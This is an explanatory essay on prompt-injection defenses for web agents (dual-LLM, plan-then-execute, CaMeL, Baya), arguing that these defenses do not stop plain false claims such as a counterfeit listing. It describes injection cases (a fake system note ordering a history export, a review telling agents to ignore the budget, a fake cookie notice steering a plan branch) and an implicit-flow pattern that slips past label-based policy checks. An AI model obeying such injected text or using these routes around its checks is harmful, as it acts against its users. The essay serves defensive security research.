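# Capability-based and information-flow agent designs against false claims on web pages

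## How these agent designs work, and what a false claim changes

An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model (LLM) act on a user's behalf, for example by searching the web, sending email, filling a shopping cart or paying. Much of what an agent reads is written by strangers. Since 2022 security researchers have worried above all about prompt injection, in which text in outside content makes the model follow an attacker's instruction. The most thorough defenses are agent designs in which outside text cannot affect the choice of actions. The best known of these are the dual-LLM pattern, plan-then-execute and CaMeL.

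A web page can contain false claims as well as harmful instructions. A false claim is untrue data, such as a wrong price, another seller's name or an invented description, that includes no instruction to the agent. How the designs handle a false claim depends on how they are built.

### The observe-and-act loop

Most agents run a loop. Software gives the model the user's request and everything the agent has seen so far, the model writes the next action, and the software performs it and adds the result to the model's next input. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, describes a simple way to build this. The developer tells the model to write a line such as `action:search_email(...)` whenever it needs a search. A short script scans the output for that pattern, runs the search and pastes the results into the next prompt.

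The loop is usually called ReAct, after the paper by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022). At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o_t* and picks an action *a_t* according to a policy π(*a_t* | *c_t*), where the context *c_t* = (*o_1*, *a_1*, …, *o_{t−1}*, *a_{t−1}*, *o_t*) holds all observations and actions so far. *ReAct* added "thoughts", which the model writes and which change only the context. One test used WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million real products, where the agent had to buy something that fitted a request, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than $140. It succeeded on 40% of 500 test requests with thoughts and 30.1% without them, compared with 59.6% for human experts.

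All the agent's information is in *c_t*, which makes the loop flexible but also vulnerable to prompt injection. The user's request and a stranger's product description reach the model as one stream of text, and no known method makes a model reliably follow the request while treating the description only as information. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that he coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a form runs as a database command.

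The timing of an injection makes the problem worse. In *Position*, a paper that argues against the loop for web agents, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) point out that the attacker's words arrive exactly when the model is choosing what to click, type or submit, often inside the user's logged-in account. Their sample injection is a fake system note on a page that tells the agent to open the settings and export the user's browsing history. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because somebody without authority tricks it into using its own authority for them. Willison expects the obvious remedy, human approval of every action, to fail because users learn to click "OK" as fast as they can.

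### Two models, then a fixed plan

Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads the untrusted content but cannot call tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model asks for the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller replaces the name with the email's text, runs the quarantined model on it and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then tells the controller to display `$VAR2`. Throughout, the privileged model sees only the variable names, not the email or the summary. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only has to pick from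 a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the privileged model, since a category name leaves no room for an injected instruction.

The privileged model in this scheme may still decide step by step. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe the stricter plan-then-execute pattern, in which the model commits to its actions before the agent reads any outside data. For example, a plan to send today's schedule to a boss has one call to read the calendar and another to email the result to an address taken from the user's request. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third call but, as they note, it can still rewrite the body of the email. The plan can handle far more tasks if the model writes it as a program instead of a list, with loops,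 conditions and calls to a quarantined model. Piet and colleagues call this compile-and-execute. In all these variants, the privileged model writes the plan from the user's request and does not read untrusted content.

A program written in advance cannot improvise as an agent loop can, so it may not suit real web tasks. Piet and colleagues judged by hand whether a programmer could write such a program for each of the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. They judged that it was possible for every task and that 699 tasks needed no language model at run time. However, they ran no agent, and they assumed that each site offers a complete set of trusted functions. One of the benchmark's own sites, a forum, offers functions for only a third of its tasks.

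### Labels on values

A fixed plan can still go wrong if the values passed through it are wrong. The standard example, which Willison takes from the CaMeL paper, is a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are both in the meeting notes. The planner writes a correct plan, and the quarantined model looks up the address in the notes. If an attacker has planted an instruction there, the quarantined model returns the attacker's address, and the document goes to the wrong person.

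CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps the two models and adds an interpreter, ordinary software that runs the plan line by line. The plan is a program in a restricted version of Python, and the interpreter attaches a label to every value in it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of such systems, writes CaMeL's label as a pair of sets, the sources that have influenced the value and the components that may read it. When the program combines two values, the result carries the sources of both.

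*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension that checks a plan before it runs, uses a simpler scheme with four ranks: trusted, user, untrusted and, lowest of all, anything the quarantined model has produced. A derived value takes the lowest rank among its inputs. In the paper's sample plan, the quarantined model extracts Bob's email address from a chat channel, and the address gets the lowest rank even when it is correct. Before each action, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy, a fixed rule in ordinary code, and allows the action, refuses it or asks the user.

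A value loses its labels, and with them the record of where it came from, when software that carries the labels passes it on as plain text. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL with no policies beyond the fixed plan. The first agent pasted a summary of database records into its request to the third. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as its user's words, followed an instruction hidden in the records and added an email to an outsider.

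The "Ca" in CaMeL stands for "capabilities". In older computer security, a capability is an unforgeable permission to act, so only a program that holds the token for a file can open it. In CaMeL, a capability is a label attached to a value, recording where the value has been. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) compares the two meanings. Its own system, TACIT, applies the older one to code that an agent writes, so that a function working on secret data cannot print, save or send it. The compiler checks this before the code runs, whereas CaMeL tracks data while the program runs. Neither kind of capability checks whether a web page's claims are true, so a token that permits payment also works for fake headphones, and a false price can carry an accurate label reading "from the shop's page".

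### Control flow and data flow

Control flow is which actions an agent can take, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is how outside values reach the arguments of those actions and the conditions. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) state in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that keeping the planner away from the page fixes the control flow, but malicious content can still shape the arguments and the values on which the plan's conditions depend.

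Peters-Gill and colleagues define a control-flow plan as one that determines the agent's tool calls from the values that earlier calls return. So a plan to buy whichever item has the highest rating may legitimately buy a different item when the ratings change. Piet and colleagues compare a hijacked loop to a program that executes whatever code an attacker types in, and a manipulated plan to a program in which the attacker has altered one number. Two terms describe the second kind of damage. Outcome manipulation changes the result of the user's task without adding or replacing any action in the plan. Branch steering feeds the agent false observations so that a fixed plan takes the branch the attacker prefers.

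### The headphones

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the best-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200, a request almost identical to one Piet and colleagues use. The shop returns three listings.

| Listing | What the page shows | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | Model M from a known seller, $189, rated 4.6 | As shown |
| B | Another model, $149, rated 4.4 | As shown |
| C | Model M from its manufacturer, $99, rated 4.9 | A counterfeit with invented reviews; checkout adds a $65 fee |

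The right answer is A. The planner, which has seen the request and none of the listings, writes something like this:

```
results = search_shop("noise-cancelling headphones")
best = None
for listing in results:
    item = read_fields(listing)    # title, seller, price, rating
    if item.price < 200 and (best is None or item.rating > best.rating):
        best = item
cart = add_to_cart(best)
pay(cart)
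```

If the shop supplies price and rating as separate fields, `read_fields` can be ordinary code. If they appear only in prose, it calls a quarantined model to extract them. All three listings pass the price filter, C has the highest rating, and the program puts C in the cart and pays. The user spends $164 ($99 plus $65) on a counterfeit. That is below the $200 budget, so checking the final bill against the budget would not have stopped the purchase.

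Suppose the seller of C had tried a prompt injection, adding text to the description that tells AI assistants to ignore the budget and order the seller's $900 speakers. An agent running the loop might obey, since the injection is in its context when it picks the next action. Under the plan, the injection can do much less. If `read_fields` is ordinary code, no model reads the description. If a quarantined model reads it, the injection can corrupt the answer, for example by making the model report a rating of 5.0, and then the program buys C. The program won't add the speakers to the cart unless they appear in the search results, and it won't export the browsing history because it has no code to do so.

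If the page keeps the false fields but not the injected line, the program buys C again, and this time every component works as its designers intended. `read_fields` returns the 4.9 shown on the page. A detector that looks for instructions hidden in the text finds nothing because the text contains none. CaMeL's labels correctly record that the prices and seller names of A, B and C all came from the shop's pages, so a policy that refused every value from those pages would refuse A along with C.

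These designs reduce an injection to roughly the power of a false claim, but they don't make false claims less effective. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make nearly this point about a tool that recommends products from customer reviews. In their safer version, a separate model call reduces each review to a few fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use", and ordinary code adds up the results. A malicious review can still claim every category, but its writer could have achieved the same with a glowing review. This is a real success against prompt injection, though the seller of C can still make false claims, which was always easier than injecting instructions.

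Piet and colleagues exclude this case from their paper. They count a review containing an instruction to ignore the user's budget as an attack on the agent, but not extra praise for the second-best headphones in the price range, because that could fool a human too. They treat misinformation as a problem of information integrity that needs separate ways of checking content. This is a sensible limit for a paper about architecture, but it has an odd consequence for their task categories. They class the headphones request as "safe", meaning that a program can carry it out with no language model at run time, so an injection has nothing to act on. The eight lines above could be such a program, and they still buy the counterfeit.

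Planning is harder on most real shopping sites than in the example, because few shops offer a function called `search_shop`. The agent has to use pages and buttons, and a click at the same spot can open a product on one page and submit an order on another. Foerster and colleagues handled this by having the planner write branches in advance for what the screen might show. A quarantined vision model describes the screen, and a second quarantined call answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL plans on AgentDojo, a benchmark where the tools are named functions.

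Many of those branches depend on what the page shows, which an attacker can fake. In one attack, Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The plan had a branch for dismissing cookie notices, so when the vision model detected the fake one, the agent clicked through to the attacker's site without leaving its plan.

### Two kinds of liar

Which parts of the page are still worth consulting depends on who is lying. Listing C could belong to a third party on an honest marketplace. The seller then writes the title and description, sets the price and arranges the invented reviews. The marketplace runs the search, averages the ratings, knows which account owns the listing and calculates the total at checkout. The marketplace has no wish to deceive the user and holds several of the facts that would expose C, even if the plan includes no step to look them up. Piet and colleagues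 assume this situation. They trust website owners, reasoning that an owner who attacked its own customers would damage its reputation, and they count sellers, reviewers, commenters and advertisers as possible attackers.

The person making the false claim could also run the whole shop. The argument from reputation is weak for a site that its operator set up last week and plans to abandon next month. The operator controls the search results and their order, the ratings, the seller names, the checkout total and the confirmation page, so checking one of these against another provides no independent evidence. Foerster and colleagues include attacker-controlled websites in their threat model, alongside advertisements and forum posts on other people's sites.

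A dishonest operator may also control the functions the plan calls, as well as the data. The plan assumes that `add_to_cart` and `pay` do what their names suggest. Piet and colleagues count the code behind such functions, and its documentation, among the things a user has to trust. If the shop supplies the functions, `add_to_cart` could add an extended warranty and `pay` could start a subscription, and the program's text would look the same. Even on honest sites, they write, a single checkout function has to expose the choices about shipping and payment rather than settle them silently. The `pay(cart)` in the plan above exposes nothing, which is how the $65 gets through. An independent developer who writes these functions to operate the shop's ordinary pages can make sure that `pay` only makes the payment, but the amount still comes from the operator's page.

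## What the designs guarantee and where the guarantee ends

The core guarantee is that text on a web page cannot add an action to a fixed plan, even if an attacker completely controls the quarantined model. Let *P* be the plan, which the planner writes from the user's request before the agent reads any page. Every read from a page, with or without the quarantined model, returns a value to *P*. Let Tr(*P*) be the set of all sequences of tool calls, including their arguments, that *P* could make across all the values those reads might return. Whatever the pages contain and whatever the quarantined model does, the sequence the agent carries out belongs to Tr(*P*). An attacker who controls the values can choose among the sequences in Tr(*P*) but cannot add one.

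In the headphones plan, once the search has returned listings A, B and C, the program can only buy one of them, or fail if none costs less than $200. It can buy C because the planner wrote it to allow that purchase.

Foerster and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Without further safeguards, a dual-LLM agent lacks what they call data-flow security, which would also protect the arguments and branch conditions from untrusted data.

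The guarantee depends on ordinary software. The interpreter has to run the plan as written, and every tool call has to go through it. Piet and colleagues also ban functions such as Python's `eval`, which runs text as code, because they could turn a value from a page into an action. Their interpreter rejects any answer from a quarantined model that does not fit the type the plan declared. They point out that this checks the answer's form but not its correctness. In their example, a program approves a code change if a quarantined model judges the change valid. An attacker who fools the model gets the change approved because the answer "valid" has the right type.

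How much an injection gains over a plain false claim depends on what the quarantined model reads in one call. If it reads one listing at a time, an injection in C's description can corrupt only C's fields, but these include fields that C's seller could not have written. For example, the injection can make the model report an average rating of 5.0, even though an honest marketplace supplies that rating itself. If the model reads the whole results page at once, text in C's description can also raise A's reported price to $1,900, so the price filter removes A. Both attacks fail if the shop supplies price and rating as separate fields and ordinary code reads them. C's seller can then make only the false claims that the shop lets sellers make.

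### Listing C passes every check

These designs would not block any step of the run that buys C. The planner wrote every call, the order of the calls and both conditions. The search argument comes from the user's request, and every value that `read_fields` returns has the declared type.

If C were a real bargain, genuine and well reviewed, from a maker that charges a high delivery fee, the program would make the same calls with the same arguments, and every value would carry the same label. Someone reading a complete log of the run could not tell the good purchase from the bad one. So no check that inspects only the agent's own behavior can catch the counterfeit.

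### The comparison with data-only attacks

Ordinary software has the same division. An attacker may use a memory bug to make a program run code of the attacker's choosing. Defenders can confine the program to its own control-flow graph, the map of which instruction may follow which. The attacker can then turn to a data-only attack, which leaves the control flow alone and overwrites a piece of data, such as the variable that records whether a visitor is an administrator. The program follows only legitimate paths but treats the attacker as an administrator.

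Piet and colleagues put outcome manipulation in this category. The comparison fits an injection against the quarantined model well. The page shows a rating of 4.6, but the program receives 5.0 because an attacker changed the value in between. A second, independent reading of the page could expose the change.

It fits a false claim less well. In a data-only attack on software, the attacker overwrites a correct value that they had no right to change, and programmers can prevent this by fixing the bug or guarding the memory. The seller of C, however, has the right to fill in the title and price of C's listing. The value was already false when the seller wrote it, and the program received it intact, so protecting the data against tampering does not help.

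### What the machine-checked account covers

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a formal account of plan-then-execute agents, including the dual-LLM pattern, and checks it with about 31,600 lines in the proof-checking program Isabelle/HOL. AI coding tools helped generate the proofs, but this matters little for their validity because Isabelle verifies every step. Readers still have to judge whether the definitions describe real agents.

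In the dual-LLM part, a plan is a list of simple commands: read a trusted input, read untrusted content, ask the quarantined model a question, call a tool, or jump to another line. Two agents run the same plan under the same runtime monitor, software that allows or refuses each call. In the reference agent, the quarantined model answers questions with an honest function *q_V*. In the other agent, it answers with a function *q_O* chosen by the attacker, which may use everything the question passes to the model, including the user's private data. No rule in the language lets an answer turn into a tool call, so an injection cannot add a call and can only make an answer wrong.

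That part of the result comes from how Dongol defines the language, and an implementation has to enforce it. The theorems concern leaks. Two runs leak if the attacker sends the same content in both, the user's secrets differ, and the attacker observes something different. In symbols, Act(*r₁*) = Act(*r₂*) and Obs(*r₁*) ≠ Obs(*r₂*) for runs *r₁* and *r₂* with different secrets. An agent is relatively secure if the reference agent can already reproduce each of its leaks. This comparison allows disclosures that the task requires. For example, an assistant may send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, if that is its job, but an injection must not make it send a password reset code.

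Three small dual-LLM agents show how far a wrong answer can reach:

| Agent | What the plan does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | Asks the quarantined model to answer an email, gives it the user's private notes, and sends the reply | Leaks, because a corrupted answer can quote the notes |
| CaMeL-style labels | Runs the same plan, but the monitor refuses to send private values | Secure whatever the quarantined model answers, but the monitor refuses the honest reply too |
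| Labels and a branch | Sends the attacker 1 or 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks, because both numbers are public and the choice between them reveals a bit of the notes |

When an agent's plan contains a branch, the agent makes only permitted calls with permitted values, but the attacker can still profit from which call the plan selects. CaMeL has a stricter mode that also labels values according to the conditions that led to them. Dongol says this mode is designed to close the leak but leaves the proof to future work.

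All these results are about secrets reaching an attacker. Dongol explicitly excludes hijacking that makes an agent act wrongly without leaking anything, and places it with a separate family of integrity properties. These include conditions on endorsement, the deliberate step that lets an untrusted value count as trusted for one purpose. The purchase of C is one of the excluded cases. The reference agent's quarantined model accurately reports the 4.9 shown on the page, and the reference agent buys C too. Since both agents behave identically, the purchase does not violate relative security.

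The account also leaves out tools whose reply depends on the call, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. `search_shop` is one of these tools if a dishonest operator owns the shop. The operator sees the query before choosing what to return, so if the query reveals that the user's limit is $200, the operator can invent a listing at $195. Even the proofs about leaks do not apply here as they stand, because the query may carry the user's data.

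### Baya and its scope

Piet and colleagues argued for compile-and-execute web agents but did not build one. Several of them have since built one called Baya, which works in two separate phases (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*).

Before anyone uses the system, the developers prepare trusted functions for each website. The functions use the site's own programming interface where one exists and otherwise run scripts that operate its ordinary pages. Each function has a contract that lists its input and output types, what must be true before the call, what the call changes, and which errors it can return. For example, the contract for product search specifies a list of records as output, each with an identifier, a name, a price, a stock indicator, an optional rating and a link.

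When a request comes in, a coding model searches the catalog of functions, writes a Python program and tests it against simulated responses. The model has no access to the network or to live pages. A separate process then runs the program on the real site. If the program fails, Baya sends it back to the coding model with a restricted error message, and the model may revise it up to three times.

The planner needs that error channel because real sites have undocumented rules, and without error messages it would often get stuck. But an error message that repeated a product description would pass a stranger's text straight to the planner. The contracts therefore allow messages such as "quantity is required" and forbid any that include stored or user-written content.

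Chow and colleagues tested Baya on 581 tasks from WebArena Verified, an audited revision of the WebArena benchmark. Baya completed 77.8% of them across three planner models. An agent running the observe-and-act loop completed 66.7% with both a browser and the same functions, and 55.1% with a browser alone. Baya's advantage over the loop agent with both depended a good deal on the model, ranging from 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Baya cost about $0.70 and took 327 seconds per task, compared with $0.34 and 87 seconds for the loop agent that had the functions.

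On WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents, no attack succeeded against Baya in 84 test cases with any of three models. Injections influenced some intermediate step of the loop agents in a reported average of 16.2% of cases with the functions and 25.5% without them. Attackers completed their goal against a loop agent in only one of the twelve combinations of agent, model and site, where they succeeded in 5.6% of cases. Baya's design should prevent these attacks, so its result mainly shows that the implementation has no obvious hole. Baya completed fewer of the users' own tasks in some of these tests. On the forum site with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it finished 61.1%, while the loop agent with the functions finished 91.7% and also resisted every attack.

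None of this measures false claims. Chow and colleagues exclude outcome manipulation, misinformation and false information from their security goal, and they trust website operators. Their example of outcome manipulation is a seller whose injected text gets an agent to buy a counterfeit. A seller who simply lies is outside their scope both because the attack contains no injection and because it changes only the outcome.

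Baya's safeguards would not happen to stop the purchase of listing C. The price of 99.0 has the type that the contract requires. The simulated tests check that the program copes with missing fields, wrong types, empty results and failed calls, and C's listing causes none of these. Only an observable failure triggers a revision, and the purchase of C ends in a success message. In 616 of 627 recorded runs, no model read any website content after the program started, which leaves almost no room for an injection. Ordinary code compared the values instead, and such code accepts a rating of 4.9 without checking whether it is true.

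### Judgment Integrity

One might expect a broader definition of security to cover false claims. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* by comparing an agent to a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. A compiler is correct if the instructions preserve the meaning of the source. They argue that an agent is likewise secure if its actions preserve the user's intent, and they break this down into four properties.

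| Property | What it requires | An example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool Integrity | Each tool does only what its interface declares | An image generator secretly copies the user's login keys |
| Instruction Integrity | Every action traces back to an instruction from the user | The agent forwards files because an email told it to |
| Data Flow Integrity | Values enter tool calls only as rules about their origin allow | A report to a teammate includes passwords from a settings file |
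| Judgment Integrity | Irrelevant content does not sway the agent's decisions | A paper's praise of itself earns it a better review |

Judgment Integrity comes closest to the counterfeit. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted data that the agent must read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) the agent's decision. An attacker adds or changes content δ, which gives *d* ⊕ δ. Qu and colleagues call δ task-irrelevant if it leaves the "ground-truth answer" unchanged, meaning the answer that sound reasoning would reach. The property requires, for every task-irrelevant δ,

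*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*).

Suppose the seller of C adds the claim that experts everywhere regard these headphones as the best ever made. The claim changes neither price nor rating, so it is task-irrelevant and the decision must stay the same. The headphones program meets this requirement because it never uses the description.

Suppose an honest listing for C identifies the product as a copy, gives $164 as the full price and shows no reviews, and δ replaces these details with the manufacturer's name, a price of $99 and a rating of 4.9. A correct reasoner working from the page would then answer C instead of A, so δ is task-relevant and the equation does not constrain the agent. An agent that ignored changes in price and rating would be useless for shopping. A false claim falls more clearly outside the property the more it bears on the decision.

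One could also read "ground-truth answer" as a fact about the world. A is then the right purchase whatever C's seller writes, the false price counts as task-irrelevant, and the equation requires the agent to still choose A. One of Qu and colleagues' examples, planted product reviews that make a shopping agent misjudge quality, is closer to this reading. But no agent could satisfy the equation on this reading, because *J* depends only on *q* and the page. Suppose the shop shows the same page *d\** in two worlds, one where C is genuine and the right choice, and another where C is counterfeit and A is right. *J* gives the same answer in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. This is true however capable the model is, so the agent needs some input besides the page.

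Qu and colleagues argue that their four properties are jointly sufficient because, at each step, an agent either makes a judgment, builds an action or executes one, and each way of corrupting these operations violates one of the properties. The purchase of C is a counterexample if "secure" means that the user gets what they intended. The tools behave as declared, the user asked for the purchase, no private data goes anywhere it should not, and the decision follows from the relevant fields. The seller corrupted none of the agent's operations but gave them false inputs. The properties are still useful, but they describe an agent that reasons faithfully from data that may be wrong.

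### Why CaMeL's data-flow protection counts as both full and absent

Qu and colleagues give CaMeL their highest rating for Data Flow Integrity, which they reserve for protection that a system provably enforces. They give it no credit for Judgment or Tool Integrity. Foerster and colleagues, whose agent builds on CaMeL, write that the dual-LLM design does not prevent data-flow attacks. Both descriptions are accurate, and they differ for two reasons.

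The two assessments cover different systems. The full version of CaMeL has labels and policies, but Foerster and colleagues removed the policies, both to study the worst case and for a practical reason. A policy for `send_email` can restrict the recipient, because the function has a fixed meaning and a named argument, whereas the effect of `click(x, y)` depends on the page, so a policy has nothing comparable to restrict. They conclude that any protection of data flow for agents that operate a screen will be probabilistic. Qu and colleagues qualify their high rating by saying that the guarantees hold under well-defined policies. People have to write those policies for each tool, which becomes impractical when there are many third-party tools.

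The two groups also mean different things by data flow. Qu and colleagues' Data Flow Integrity mostly concerns where the user's sensitive data may go. Their example policy is a list of approved email recipients, which stops an attacker from receiving private files. Foerster and colleagues' data-flow security concerns whether outside values can influence what the plan does. A shopping agent could fully protect the user's card number and still let a stranger's rating determine which product it buys.

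Even for secrets, "provably" is too strong. Dongol observes that CaMeL's designers argued for its security from the design but did not prove it, and the agent with a branch in the earlier table leaks while passing every label check. The safest claim is that CaMeL enforces existing policies on the flows its labels track. In this example, nobody has yet written a policy specifying which source may vouch for a rating, so the label on C's 4.9 has no effect.

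### The case for a narrow scope

The strongest reason to design for control flow alone is that the guarantee does not depend on the model's behavior. Defenses that train a model to resist injections, or that scan for suspicious text, have a poor record once attackers adapt. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues that broke twelve such defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The dual-LLM result covers every possible answer function *q_O*, so a cleverer injection does not weaken the guarantee.

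A fixed plan also blocks the attacks with the widest reach. A hijacked loop can use any tool the agent has, so a review on a shopping site could cause a bank transfer. Under a fixed plan, a review can at worst make the shopping task go wrong. Piet and colleagues stress another advantage, which is that a person or another program can inspect the whole program before the agent opens a page. An inspector would notice, for instance, that the headphones plan calls `pay(cart)` without checking the total.

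Extending the guarantee to cover whether a page's claims are true would weaken it. An agent has to judge from evidence whether a listing is honest, and it can only do so with some probability of error. The combined guarantee would have to replace the absolute statement "no page can add an action" with a statement about likelihood.

The arguments for leaving false claims to somebody else are weaker. Piet and colleagues exclude content that would also deceive a human or a non-AI program. Nearly every false value would deceive a non-AI program, since any program that sorts by rating will treat a false rating as true. It is less clear that a human would be deceived. A person buying C would see the $65 fee on the checkout page before paying, and might wonder why a manufacturer sells its own $189 headphones for $99. The eight-line program does neither, so it can choose a listing that many shoppers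 would reject, and the comparison with a human does not excuse that failure.

Piet and colleagues also describe the damage from outcome manipulation as bounded, because the attacker cannot cause actions outside the program. That restriction limits the kind of action but not its size. The headphones plan compares the listed price with $200 and then pays whatever the checkout charges, so a $650 fee would go through as easily as a $65 one. The bound is reassuring for a program that finds forum posts, but when a program spends money, the loss is capped only by whatever limits the planner wrote.

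Proving only a narrow guarantee is sensible, but that guarantee is a poor basis for deciding that a shopping task is safe. An extension that covers false claims must also preserve the design's existing protections. Showing the planner a suspicious listing and asking for its opinion would weaken them, because it would put the seller's text in front of the model that chooses the actions. Baya's design does not allow even an error message to do this. A compatible extension has to put its extra reads, comparisons and refusals in the plan or the policies before the agent opens the shop.

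## Finding every decision that a web page can influence

Adding checks to a fixed plan starts with finding the steps that need them. An audit finds these steps by tracing each outside value from the line that reads it to every line that uses it.

There are few ways to use a value. In the plan language that Dongol defines for the proofs, a value in memory can become part of a tool call's arguments, help compute another value, or decide which line runs next. Computing another value only passes the influence along, so page data reaches an action either through its arguments or through a condition. Ordinary programs disguise these two routes, and an auditor will miss fewer of them by marking five kinds of place:

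- an argument of an action, such as the item that goes into `add_to_cart`
- a yes-or-no condition, such as `price < 200`
- a selection, such as "highest rated", where the page supplies every competitor
- a loop or stop condition, including any error that ends the run
- the report to the user, who may act on it

For each mark, the auditor writes down the field that controls the decision, a false value that would change the decision, and the harm that would follow.

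Let *x* = (*x₁*, …, *xₙ*) be all the values that the pages return, and let *D*(*x*) be the decision. Field *i* influences *D* if there are two inputs *x* and *x′* that differ only in field *i* and give *D*(*x*) ≠ *D*(*x′*). This definition covers fields that affect the decision through a condition as well as fields whose values are copied into it.

An auditor can test this by running the plan on invented pages, changing one field at a time and comparing the tool calls. One starting page is not enough, because some fields may affect the outcome only in combination. Suppose listing C in the headphones example really costs $250 and has a rating of 4.2. Changing only the price to $99 leaves A the winner, and changing only the rating to 4.9 leaves C over budget, but a seller who changes both gets the sale. Starting from a page where C already costs $99 would show that the rating matters.

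### The headphones plan, line by line

Here is the plan again, with line numbers:

```
1  results = search_shop("noise-cancelling headphones")
2  best = None
3  for listing in results:
4      item = read_fields(listing)    # title, seller, price, rating
5      if item.price < 200 and (best is None or item.rating > best.rating):
6          best = item
7  cart = add_to_cart(best)
8  pay(cart)
```

Line 2 uses no page data. Lines 4 and 6 only move page data around. The other lines, and the message that a real agent would send at the end, contain these decisions:

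| Line | Decision | Controlling field | Possible false value | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which products compete | Search results | The operator leaves out A, or a seller lists ordinary headphones as noise-cancelling | The program never considers the right product, or buys the wrong kind |
| 3 | When to stop comparing | Number of listings | One seller posts dozens of copies and fills the results | Better listings never reach the comparison |
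| 5 | Whether a listing fits the budget | Listed price | $99, with the rest of the price moved into a fee | An item over the budget passes |
| 5 | Which listing wins | Rating | 4.9, from invented reviews | The program buys a counterfeit |
| 5 | Which listing wins a tie | Order of the results | The operator puts a paid listing first | The program buys the promoted product |
| 5 | Whether the run finishes | Presence of a rating | The field is blank | The comparison fails and the user gets nothing |
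| 7 | What goes into the cart | Product identifier | The identifier opens a refurbished version | The user receives something other than what the program compared |
| 8 | What the user pays, and on what terms | Checkout page | A $65 fee, or a subscription | The cost exceeds the listed price and perhaps the budget |
| After 8 | What the user believes | Title, seller and confirmation | "Model M from its manufacturer" | The user does not dispute the charge |

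Some of these are easy to miss because the program never names the field. Line 5 doesn't mention the order of the results, but it compares ratings with `>`, so the first listing wins a tie. Ratings with one decimal place often tie. In line 8, `pay` reads the total itself, so an auditor also has to look inside each function for values that it reads on its own.

The audit also shows which false claims affect the purchase. Listing C has a false seller name, a misleading price and a false rating, but only the rating decides the purchase. The program would still buy C if the listing showed its full price of $164, since that is within the budget. It would also buy C if the seller name were honest, because no condition uses the seller. This is a weakness, since the program would buy from anyone. The seller's name matters only afterwards, when the user reads the order summary and has to decide whether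 anything is wrong.

### Influence that leaves no copy

When the loop ends, `best` holds C's title, seller, price and rating, and nothing from listing A. But the result still depends on A's rating, because a rating of 5.0 would have made A the winner. This is an implicit flow, in which a value influences a result through a condition without being copied into it.

Labels can miss implicit flows, in which data affects a value without being copied into it. Suppose a plan sets `approved = True` only if a page shows a rating above 4.5. A system that tracks only copied data would label `approved` as trusted because the planner wrote `True`, even though the page's rating determined whether the assignment happened.

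*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which presents the LLMbda calculus, gives the example of a plan that emails an attacker if an account balance exceeds some threshold. The condition reads a secret, so CaMeL treats the email as depending on that secret and refuses to send it. But if the condition changes a variable instead, CaMeL raises the variable's label only on the branch that runs, so it misses the leak through the other branch.

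Their example uses a bank balance, but the same pattern works with a rating:

```
suspect = True
buy = True
if item.rating > 4.5:
    suspect = False
if suspect:
    buy = False
if buy:
    pay(cart)
```

If the rating is 4.9, the program sets `suspect` to `False`, and that value gets the page's label. The program then skips `buy = False`, so `buy` keeps its trusted label from the second line. If the rating is 4.0, the program skips the first assignment, so `suspect` keeps its trusted label, and `buy` becomes `False` under a trusted condition. In both runs, `buy` is labeled trusted even though the rating alone determined its value. A rule that allowed payment only under trusted conditions would let the payment through.

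The pattern predates AI agents, and Garby and colleagues credit it to Fenton, with a later version by Denning. A planner could also write it without malicious intent, since treating an item as suspect until its rating is high enough looks like careful programming. The fix here is to write `buy = item.rating > 4.5`, which computes `buy` directly from the rating, so `buy` carries the rating's label. The LLMbda calculus aims for this in general by attaching a label to every value and passing labels on at every step of evaluation. It has a machine-checked proof that covers every program in the language, whereas CaMeL has no comparable theorem.

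Even with correct labels, a web page can cause harm by determining which permitted call a shopping plan makes, such as `add_to_cart(A)` or `add_to_cart(C)`. The user would accept either call in the right circumstances. The small agent from Dongol leaks private notes in a similar way, by sending 1 or 0. Auditors therefore have to list the choice itself as well as the values in each call.

A web page can cost the user money by influencing a choice among only a few options. FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels values much as CaMeL does but calls its planner again for each step, has an optional exception for such choices, which its own evaluation did not use. As Garby and colleagues describe it, values with few possibilities, such as yes-or-no answers, may pass a policy because their influence is bounded. This reasoning works when the worry is a leaked secret, since a yes-or-no answer reveals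 at most one bit. But a limit on bits does not limit how much money the user can lose. Choosing one of three listings takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, which is enough for the seller of C to make the user spend $164 on a counterfeit.

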